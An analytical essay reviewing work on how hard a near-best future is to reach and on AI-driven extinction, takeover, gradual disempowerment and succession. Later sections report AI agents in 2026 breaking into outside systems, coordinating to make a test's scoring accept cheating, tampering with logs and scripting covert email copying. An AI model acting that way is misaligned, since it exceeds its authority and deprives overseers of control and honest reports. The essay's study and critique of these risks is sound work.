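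Moorhouse and MacAskill first reply that, since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or rigid castes, and often even the victims did not see these arrangements as wrong. Today's world is also a catastrophe according to many current moral views. Some people point to the tens of billions of farm animals that live in misery each year, others to more than 70 million abortions, and others to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. These views can't all be right, but only one of them needs to be right for our world to have a grave flaw that many people don't see. A defender of common-sense utopia can answer that wealth and better technology would remove most of these flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for errors that could persist even when everyone is rich and content.

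A common-sense utopia could still go wrong in how it treats digital minds. It rules out most of their suffering, but people might still own them as they own software today. The digital minds might then live far less well than they could have, or ownership might be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work. Stopping a program or altering it heavily might also count as a death, and if death is bad in itself, this harm could happen on an enormous scale. Giving digital minds full voting rights is also risky, because they could multiply quickly and soon outvote humans. That would be a disaster on any view that gives human values special importance.

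A future could also go wrong by having the wrong population size. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view adds up only the amount by which each person's wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and subtracts any shortfall. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has a trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, the smaller population is worth 1 trillion units and the larger one 5 trillion. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, the smaller population is worth 900 billion units and the larger one minus 5 trillion. Everyone in both populations is glad to be alive, so neither population would have any reason to notice a mistake.

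Theories of wellbeing could also diverge in how they rank futures. Hedonism counts only conscious experience, preference-satisfactionism counts getting what one wants, and objective-list theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today all three have much the same practical implications, because money, health and education improve lives under each of them. But a civilisation that can design minds could fill space with beings that feel bliss and know and achieve nothing. This might be the best possible future under hedonism, but it could lack almost everything of value under an objective-list theory.

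Mistakes in allocating space may be the hardest to undo, because the first wave of settlement could claim nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few people might own most of these resources. Dividing them equally would give a great deal to people who would waste their share or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left untouched, which others would see as giving up nearly all the value the future could have.

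A mistake about time could be just as expensive. Suppose that a civilisation in 2100 counts each year as 2% less important than the one before, and that it ought to count them equally. It could make the next year better by one unit, at the cost of half a unit in every year from 2300 onwards for a million years. By its own reckoning, the losses add up to only about 0.44 of a unit, so it accepts, and gives up nearly 500,000 units. (The original example, in a footnote in Forethought's edition of the essay, starts the losses in 2250. That is slightly too early, because at 2% the civilisation would turn the offer down.)

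Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable views would accept as great, though they don't say which answer to any of these questions is correct. Their argument is strongest for digital minds and for population size, where knowing that the hundred billion people in the description are happy gives us almost no evidence about whether they have made the mistake.

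### Multiplying the factors

A single error could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the value of the future is a *product* of several factors. A world of happy, free clones might score well on happiness and freedom but close to zero on diversity, which would bring its total value close to zero. One of the essay's footnotes gives six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02.

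The essay's toy model has N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N, with an average value of 2^−N.

With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach even half of that last figure. The essay treats the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, but its formal definition uses the 99.99th, which makes the target narrower still. Working the model through with the formal definition gives these results:

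| Number of factors | Average value | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures at least half as good as that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

Nearly all of this comes from the decision to multiply. If we average the same five scores instead, about 62% of futures are mostly great. The model assumes that value is a product, so the case for that assumption has to come from elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two analogies. Wealth seems to be distributed roughly as if many causes were multiplied together. And a person who has everything except good health, and lives with chronic pain or severe depression, may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to the best lives. The second analogy is fair, but it supports a weaker claim than the model makes, because one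 serious problem can take away a large part of a good life without taking away nearly all of it.

The share of futures that are mostly great also depends a good deal on whether the five factors are independent. A society that reasons well about population ethics would probably reason well about digital minds too. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, about 13% of futures are mostly great, roughly twenty times the share with independent factors. The true share is presumably between the two.

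A comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* takes this further, arguing that if value depends on a very large number of independent factors, fixing one leaves nearly all the others wrong. The future might improve tenfold, from 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to 10⁻⁹, and still be worth almost nothing. Much more would be at stake in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth get most of the factors right together. MacAskill accepted this for 100 factors but not necessarily for five. He added that people could try to improve all the factors at once, or concentrate on cases where society has already got all but one of them right. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the practical lesson depend on the number of factors, which nobody knows.

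The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because every factor is above zero. Such futures are hard to add. If the score for the treatment of digital minds could run from −1 to 1, the average future would have a value of zero, and half of all futures would be worse than extinction. If two factors could be negative, a world with very low scores on both would have a positive value, because multiplying two negatives gives a positive. Moorhouse and MacAskill set net-negative futures aside to concentrate on making good futures better. That is a legitimate choice of topic, but it means the model can't be used to estimate the average value of all the futures we might get.

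### Which moral views are fussy

A more general argument starts from moral theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many different futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and fussy if few do. To measure this, they consider all the ways the future could go if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if only a small share of these futures, say less than 1%, come close to the best. Even if the correct view is fussy, a near-best future might still be likely, because people could come to agree on what is best and try to bring it about, or those who care about it could trade with those who don't.

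The clearest fussy views are unbounded and linear, meaning that value has no ceiling and twice the resources can produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. To achieve a very good future, a civilisation would have to reach the other galaxies and use most of them in something very close to the best way.

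Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Many people find this fanatical. The natural way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on value. If the limit is low enough for common-sense utopia to come close to it, many other futures should too.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this rarely works. Suppose first that the limit applies to the whole universe, so that total value is a function f of all the wellbeing that exists anywhere, and f flattens out towards a ceiling. The universe is probably vast and may contain huge numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity then adds a small amount d to an enormous background B. Over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is almost straight:

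f(B + d) − f(B) ≈ f′(B) × d.

Doubling what humanity adds therefore doubles the difference it makes, so in practice the bounded view ranks our options as a linear view would and is just as fussy.

However, this depends on how the curve flattens. Take f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), where k is the amount of wellbeing in one common-sense utopia. The difference that humanity makes is now

e^(−B/k) × (1 − e^(−d/k)).

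The background only rescales the result, so a single common-sense utopia still achieves about 63% of the most that humanity could ever add, however many aliens there are. The straight-line argument works only if d is small compared with k, not just compared with B. The tanh curve, which *Beyond Existential Risk* uses as its example of a bounded function, behaves in almost the same way near its ceiling. So the claim that such views are linear in practice holds for curves that flatten slowly, but not for exponential or tanh curves. This exception doesn't much help anyone who wants an easygoing view, though, because an exponential curve also drops faster and faster in the other direction, so even a minute chance of a very bad future could outweigh everything good.

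The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Such views can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Moorhouse and MacAskill set this technical fault aside and ask how such a view would combine good things with bad ones.

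A bounded theory of value could add up the goods and the bads separately, apply a limit to each total, and then combine the results (*separate* aggregation). Or it could subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit to what remains (*joint* aggregation). Suppose the bounded function is x/(x + 1), and one future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad while another has 5 units of good and no bad. Joint aggregation gives the first future 9/10 = 0.90 and the second 5/6 = 0.83, so the first is better. Separate aggregation gives the first 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and leaves the second at 0.83, so the first is much worse.

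A view that aggregates goods and bads separately is extremely fussy about anything bad. There are about 10²² stars within reach. Suppose one star system's worth of good is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on value, as a common-sense utopia would be if it counts as mostly great, and that bads work the same way. A civilisation that fills every star system but devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things then produces one star system's worth of bads. That takes it halfway to the limit on badness, which cancels half the value of everything else. The world's present wealth is about $400 trillion, and the same fraction of it would be a few millionths of a cent.

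Joint aggregation is much more forgiving, and a future with a significant share of bads could still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill class this view as easygoing but think it implausible because of what they call scale-tipping. If the goods and bads across millions of galaxies exactly cancelled out, that future would be no better than extinction. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

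A comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests avoiding the problem by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that flattens out as the number grows. One more happy star system then hardly changes either figure. MacAskill recognised this as a version of a view proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. But he said the limit would still have to apply only to humanity's own contribution, because otherwise the view becomes linear in practice. He also thought that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation. The commenter conceded both points and said that the total view seemed more likely anyway.

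Many views that put a low limit on how good a future can be make extinction look attractive, because there doesn't seem to be a matching limit on how bad it can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem anything like ten times better, whereas a hell ten times larger plausibly is ten times worse. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, a tiny chance of a vast hell can outweigh a near-certain utopia. Limiting badness as well has a worse implication. In a world already close to that limit, more suffering barely counts, so the view could approve of an enormous amount of extra suffering in return for a little happiness.

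Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible group. They have shown that it is hard to build one without awkward results. But linear views also have an awkward result, the 0.001% gamble, and every theory of population ethics has to give up something that seems obvious. Finding faults in easygoing views therefore doesn't show that they are worse than the faults of other views.

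### How much better the best uses of resources are

For linear views, most of the argument depends on how the best use of a given amount of matter and energy compares with an ordinary good use. If ordinary uses were 80% as good as the best, any large, happy civilisation would be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely that the best uses are far better than almost all others. They note that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat tails, with a few cases vastly larger than the rest. They expect value to follow the same pattern.

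Some of Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence comes from accounts of extreme experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life. They suspect that both writers exaggerated. But Russell and Dostoevsky had ordinary human brains, and other kinds of mind might be capable of much more intense experiences. In a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It is hard to know what such ratings mean, and a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

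*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, makes a claim it calls "Extremity of the Best". Roughly, the claim is that the very best likely uses of resources average more than a thousand times as much value per unit as the other uses that do some good.

Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but the paper begins by arguing that this tells us little about which arrangements future people are likely to choose. For example, almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors builds cars. This point weakens an argument in a footnote to the earlier essay, which made the same kind of appeal to possible uses.

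There is also evidence against extreme differences. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, a pattern called the Weber–Fechner law, and there are some signs that pleasure does the same. If so, equal increases in stimulation would add less and less pleasure. But the law might hold only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while holding even one is many times better than eating ice cream.

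Choices about one's own life support the same conclusion as the Weber–Fechner law. The paper offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments readers have ever had and three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. Most readers would probably take the ten years, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. However, they may just be unable to imagine an experience that good. There was no evolutionary pressure to make great joy as strong as great pain, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds designed without that history might feel joy as intense as the worst human agony.

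MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about extreme differences in value, which seems right. This need not be a retreat from the 2025 essay, which relies on a weaker claim. A linear view is fussy as long as ordinary uses of resources are less than *half* as good as the best ones, which is a far easier standard to meet than a thousandth. None of the evidence against extreme differences counts strongly against this weaker claim.

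Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that even someone unsure whether the tail is fat should expect large differences in value. With a 10% chance that the best use is 10,000 times better than an ordinary one, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good, the expected ratio is about 1,000. This calculation assumes that an ordinary good use is worth the same in both cases. If we held the value of the best use fixed instead, an ordinary use would be worth about 45% of it in expectation, and the gap would shrink to about a factor of two.

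### Refusing the gamble

The choice of what to hold fixed also arises when someone is unsure which moral view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person with equal confidence in three views. One is unbounded and values common-sense utopia at 0.0001, while the other two are bounded and each value it at 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this average because it assumes that the same amount is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Under this average, that discovery should have made people give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects hadn't changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd,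 and they prefer methods that give the unbounded view more weight, which makes the combined scale fussy too. *Beyond Existential Risk* acknowledges that philosophers have not agreed on any such method. Some philosophers doubt that comparisons between moral theories mean anything.

On some views the scale can't be used, because some pairs of futures can't be compared. Someone might think a small civilisation devoted to art and scholarship is clearly better than a 20% chance of a galaxy full of bliss and clearly worse than a 70% chance, but that neither option is better at the probabilities in between. Then no single p gives the civilisation's value, and there is no answer to whether it is mostly great. In Forethought's edition, Moorhouse and MacAskill call the assumption that this never happens "very substantive" and leave it to further work. They note that the philosopher Erik Carlson has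 shown that some views with gaps in comparability still allow ratios of value, so a gap doesn't always make measurement impossible. But if the gaps are wide, it is hard even to state the claim that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great.

Many people will refuse the gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. By the definition of the scale, anyone with that preference values the utopia at more than 0.1. On a linear view, a utopia around one star out of 10²² is worth more like 10⁻²². The intuition and the linear view can't both be right, and *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* states that the intuition is mistaken.

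One reason to distrust this intuition is that people are bad at responding to scale. In surveys, the amount they will pay to help others often barely changes with the number helped. People also tend to imagine that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same habit makes utopia look closer than it is. That argument is weaker, because raised expectations might only show that people are hard to satisfy, whatever the real value of their lives. A future can also be very good despite a low number on the scale. The joy in common-sense utopia would be real and immense even if another future were 10²² times better.

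A person might agree that 10²² utopias contain 10²² times as much that is worth having as one does, and still refuse to gamble one utopia for a chance at them because she thinks it worse to risk losing everything. If she means only that choosing the gamble would be wrong, her scale can stay linear. If she thinks the gamble itself is a worse prospect, her caution becomes part of the value function, because the scale measures value by comparing gambles and doesn't represent attitudes to risk separately. Two people who agree about what each future contains could therefore value common-sense utopia very differently, one at 0.8 and the other at 10⁻²².

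## Outcomes to avoid: extinction and loss of human control

People who disagree about how good the best futures could be can still agree on some futures to avoid. Human extinction is the obvious one. In another, people survive, perhaps comfortably, but permanently lose any say in where their civilisation goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for calling this permanent disempowerment. People must lose their practical ability to shape the aims and rules that govern AI, and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Depending on machines, or temporarily losing control of them, doesn't meet the second condition.

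### Extinction by intent and by accident

Hundreds of scientists and developers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and a common reply is to ask how. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) answer with five stories of "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They classify omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. Any omnicide fits at least one of the five resulting categories, and one that fits several goes into the first it matches. An omnicide counts as intentional if anyone meant to kill some people, even if nobody meant to kill everyone.

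In the unintentional story, robots become cheap, then popular, and then gain legal personhood. They come to outnumber humans as workers, consumers and voters. Using land for solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops, so food production shrinks, while pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. People protest, but nobody needs their work, their money or their votes. Machines kill those who rebel, and most of the others starve.

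The story about states begins with automation that lets countries make nearly everything at home. They trade less, so they have less to lose from war, and they program drone fleets to retaliate automatically. One border violation then sets off a series of attacks that leaders can't stop without looking weak. In the story about institutions, self-sufficient robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen. In the story about individuals, people who want humanity gone rehearse their attack in simulated worlds. In the last story, an AI system seeks wider abilities because humans might switch it off. It wins a war with the help of human allies and keeps the survivors entertained until machines can run the economy alone. Then it uses living things, including people, as raw material.

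These stories show that omnicide is conceivable, but they don't show how likely it is. Some of their dates have already passed. The robotics companies learn to automate most of their AI research in 2025. By its own figures, Anthropic had not yet done this in August 2026. Critch and Tsimerman also leave extinction through falling birth rates out of their taxonomy because nobody is killed, though they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing.

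Sorting by intent is useful because an accident and a terrorist plot need different safeguards. However, four of the five stories happen because one party stops needing another, and sorting by intent doesn't show this shared cause. Countries stop needing each other's trade, robotics companies stop needing the outside economy, and the AI rulers stop needing human workers. In the unintentional story, the whole economy stops needing people.

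### The argument for a takeover by misaligned AI

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its designers didn't intend. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, sets out the reasons for expecting such a system to take control by 2100. The argument has four premises:

1. It will be possible to build AI that could disempower humanity. Dung bases this on the speed of recent progress and the level that AI has already reached.
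2. If it is possible, someone will do it, because developers have strong incentives to go ahead and find it hard to agree to hold back.
3. Aligning such a system is a hard technical problem, and many developers may try, so at least one powerful system will be misaligned.
4. Disempowering humanity would help an AI to achieve a wide range of goals, so a misaligned system will try to do it.

The argument's conclusion is that a system able to disempower humanity will succeed if it tries. The fourth premise doesn't require AI to hate people or want power for its own sake, because almost any long-term project is easier with more resources and with nobody able to shut it down. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

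The fourth premise is the weakest, largely because "misaligned" covers so much. The third premise is easy to accept if "misaligned" just means behaving like a chatbot that flatters users because flattery earned high ratings in training. But such a chatbot has no obvious reason to seek control of the world. The fourth premise requires a system that has long-range goals, recognizes that people stand in the way, and isn't held back by anything else it learned in training. Suppose each premise's probability assumes the earlier ones are true. If the first three are each 90% likely and the fourth is 30% likely, the chance that all four are true is about 22%. Raising the fourth to 90% brings the total to about 66%.

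The conclusion is also too quick to assume that a system that tries to take control would succeed. A system might make its attempt too early and fail, which would warn everyone else. Several AIs with different goals might get in each other's way.

An AI with strange goals might simply leave people alone, or find it worthwhile to trade with them. The economist Robin Hanson has long hoped that law and property rights would keep the peace between humans and machines, much as they do between people who don't share each other's values. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this works only under a condition. Let D be what an AI would lose by doing without humans, C the cost to it of a conflict, and S the share of resources that humans need. Law protects people from an AI that doesn't care about them only while

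D + C > S.

Suppose D is 8, C is 2 and S is 5, all in the same units. The AI does better by respecting human property, because D + C is 10, which is more than S. Once machines can do everything people do, D falls to 0. The total is then only 2, which is less than S, so the AI no longer does better by respecting human property. The paper applies the same reasoning to a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AIs the right to make contracts and own property. Such rights support repeated trade only while the trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement.

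A common answer is that AI could make the economy so large that humans would need only a tiny fraction of it. The paper replies that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to provide even that fraction. This is right but incomplete. By the paper's own condition, a smaller S means a smaller C is enough to deter an attack, so the outcome depends on whether people can keep the losses from conflict high enough to deter machines far more capable than they are. An AI also wouldn't need to attack anyone if it could outbid people for land, energy and materials.

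### Gradual disempowerment

Companies and governments could stop needing people even if no AI ever disobeyed an order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that large institutions serve human interests fairly well, and give two reasons. People control these institutions deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people to function. A government that ruins its citizens loses the workers, taxpayers and soldiers it relies on. This dependence is easy to overlook because every large society has had it.

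In the economy, AI replaces human labour first and then human decisions about what to produce and where to invest. Most people lose their wages and, with them, their power as customers. Firms then have less reason to make what most people want and more reason to serve whoever still has money, including other firms run by machines. Each company may be acting sensibly when it automates, because its competitors will undercut it if it doesn't.

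The effect on culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out. Once AI produces most of the writing, film and conversation, a culture can greatly harm people and still flourish. AI systems could also become very good at exploiting psychological weaknesses.

States have historically needed their citizens' taxes, labour and consent. Oil-rich governments can live on oil revenue, and many political scientists think this is one reason they answer less to the public. AI could reduce a state's dependence on its citizens further, by letting it collect revenue from automated firms, run its offices without civil servants and police its streets without recruiting anyone. Politicians might still pass the laws, but AI would advise on them, draft them and carry them out. Officials could come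 to regard human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

Today, when one of these areas fails people, they can usually push back through the others. Voters can demand regulation when companies harm them, and citizens can strike or fund an opposition when the government does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all of these checks at once. Firms with more economic power could buy more political influence and use it to win rules that favour further automation. In a culture shaped by AI, people could come to see resistance as backward or unkind. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more efficiently than humans do. At the extreme, people couldn't secure even food and shelter, and they would have no way to regain control.

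Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that all humans would be disempowered unless AI was misaligned. People who own capital would still receive an income after wages disappeared. Even if AIs earned wages, those wages could fall to subsistence because it would be easy to make more AIs, and governments could tax what was left. Human owners would therefore have most of the money, and AI-made culture would have to please them. Davidson also doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose out, since they could ask a truthful AI adviser what was about to happen to them. He thinks power is more likely to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is ten times less likely than either that concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He describes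 the piece as rough notes from a couple of days' reading.

His economic point is good, because the loss of wages doesn't by itself transfer anything to machines. But shares are only useful while the state enforces the owner's claim, and if it stops, someone who lives on dividends can't go back to work. His cultural point is weaker. Culture shapes what people want as well as supplying it, so customers with plenty of money might pay for things that undermine them.

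People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

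Davidson eventually came up with a version that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty companies develop frontier AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it is slightly misaligned and very profitable. Its users come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more. People who object use AI less and so lose influence. Davidson is unsure whether such mild misalignment could last, since millions of AI researchers would be working on the problem at high speed. Either they would be aligned well enough to solve it, or something worse than mild misalignment would be stopping them.

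Jedlička objects that people would fight back, partly because they have done so before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters have struck for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the Luddites did. Jedlička expects the people whose living depends on AI to form a bloc, and the people it has displaced to oppose them. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

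This argument is more persuasive about whether the decline would be smooth than about where it would end. The machine-breakers had little direct effect, and a strike works only if someone needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore be strongest early, while employers and armies still rely on people, and would weaken as gradual disempowerment removes that reliance. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a later revolt, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order. British history fits his view that the change would not be smooth, since one king was executed and another deposed, but the monarchy still lost its power and became ceremonial.

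Davidson adds that people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and use AI to help them respond. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, provided they act before they lose their leverage.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several cases in which their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. The most serious was at OpenAI in July, when agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the break-in as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

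*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unapproved message board. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was meant to be working separately. The agents put much of their effort into getting the test's scoring system to accept cheating, and they tried to tamper with logs.

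Live Science reports another case in *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending entered an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. The service held no individual claims, but OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government. The company has since said that its agents affected dozens of outside parties, and it cancelled the planned October release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its instructions. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

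The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls such events a significant loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July incident plausibly met that definition while it lasted, since OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, several days after the attack. It was far from permanent disempowerment, because people found out what had happened, stopped it, investigated and changed their plans. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing the investigators reported suggests that they sought lasting power over anyone. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task, a tool or a password.

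The incidents are still relevant to the argument for takeover. Agents with a narrow, ordinary goal sought unauthorized access because it was useful to them, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. They also cooperated, which should reduce confidence that many AIs would keep one another in check. This makes Dung's fourth premise somewhat more plausible, but the agents' goal ended with the test, and the premise requires goals that continue for years. The incidents are much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, which would happen through uses of AI that people had approved.

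How much more we can infer from the attack depends on its causes, which a six-day inquiry couldn't settle. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outsiders to find out, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A full answer could take months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. The findings don't establish whether there will be another, and smaller disclosures have followed.

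### Whether AI successors would be a catastrophe

Some people who expect AI to replace humanity don't think it would be a disaster. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, has defended this view in talks and interviews since 2023. He argues that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or could make everyone stop developing AI. He expects researchers to figure out how intelligence works and continue past the human level, and he expects the most intelligent beings to gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks we should prepare for this succession and can take pride in it, as parents do in children who surpass them.

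Sutton's premises are close to Dung's first two, and they differ mainly over whether to welcome the result. But even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to think it good. Sutton's argument that it is good rests on the comparison with children.

Hanson has done more to defend the comparison. Values have always changed from one generation to the next, and our ancestors would find much of modern life appalling. Our biological descendants, with the technology to redesign their own minds, might become as strange to us as any machine. He argues that if we don't call that a catastrophe, we shouldn't call it one when the descendants are artificial, particularly since they would start with so much of our culture. On his view, much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, combined with prejudice against minds that aren't made like ours.

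One reply is that earlier changes in values had limits because every generation had human bodies, needed other people, and felt pain and affection in roughly the same way. An AI's goals come from its training and could fall well outside those limits. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that only a narrow range of futures is near-best, even a modest difference in values could lose most of the future's potential value. Hanson can answer that human descendants might lose it too. They might, but to treat the two cases as equal, he would need to show that AI values are no more likely to go wrong.

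The comparison with children fails completely if the successors have no experiences. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Strange values can still matter to whoever holds them, but a system that feels nothing has, on most views, no welfare, however intelligently it behaves. There is no accepted test for experience in machines, so a civilisation could unknowingly replace itself with systems that feel nothing.

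The usual definitions don't settle whether replacement by AI successors would be an existential catastrophe. Baum and colleagues count machines descended from human engineering as human civilisation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't call it extinction if a morally valuable successor remains. Greaves proposes defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The answer then depends on the expected value of the successors' future and on what fraction counts as large. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humans stay and nothing if everything ends. Someone thinks AI successors have a 50% chance of having experiences, and that their future would be worth 80 if they did and nothing if they didn't. Succession then has an expected value of 40, a loss of 60. That is a catastrophe if the threshold is half of all expected value, but not if it is 90%. Someone certain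 that the successors had experiences would expect a loss of only 20, which is below both thresholds.

People could also hand over decisions without disappearing. Davidson thinks it might be a grave mistake *not* to give control to well-aligned AI, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates control over AI from control over the things people care about, which they might keep without controlling AI. It also reports the philosopher Adam Bales's three kinds of disempowerment: AI could exercise power over people (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A benevolent AI government could leave everyone rich and free in daily life and still disenfranchise them. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on whether self-government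 matters in itself or only for its results, and on whether people could take the power back if the government changed.

How a succession happens also matters. If AI kills everyone, those people are wronged, however happy the machines are afterwards. If people freely chose to have fewer children over many centuries while conscious machines took over, nobody would have been killed, and Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy wouldn't include it. Many people would still regard the end of humanity as a loss, but Hanson and Sutton could see it as one generation succeeding another.

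Even someone who finds their case attractive has a reason to wait. People who keep control can still hand it over once they know whether the machines feel anything, but they may be unable to reclaim it afterward. Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed also suggests that they would lose little by waiting. Sutton would reply that nobody can make everyone wait, but that leaves open whether people should try to coordinate.

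## Outcomes to avoid: permanent tyranny and suffering on a vast scale

AI could end self-government for nearly everyone while remaining under human control, if it obeyed only a very small number of people. Davidson considers this outcome more likely than the gradual disempowerment of everyone.

### Why past dictatorships ended

A dictator depends on other people to patrol the streets, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and they can stop. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in 1989 as soon as the army changed sides. Dictators also die, and their regimes may not survive them for long. Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco's death.

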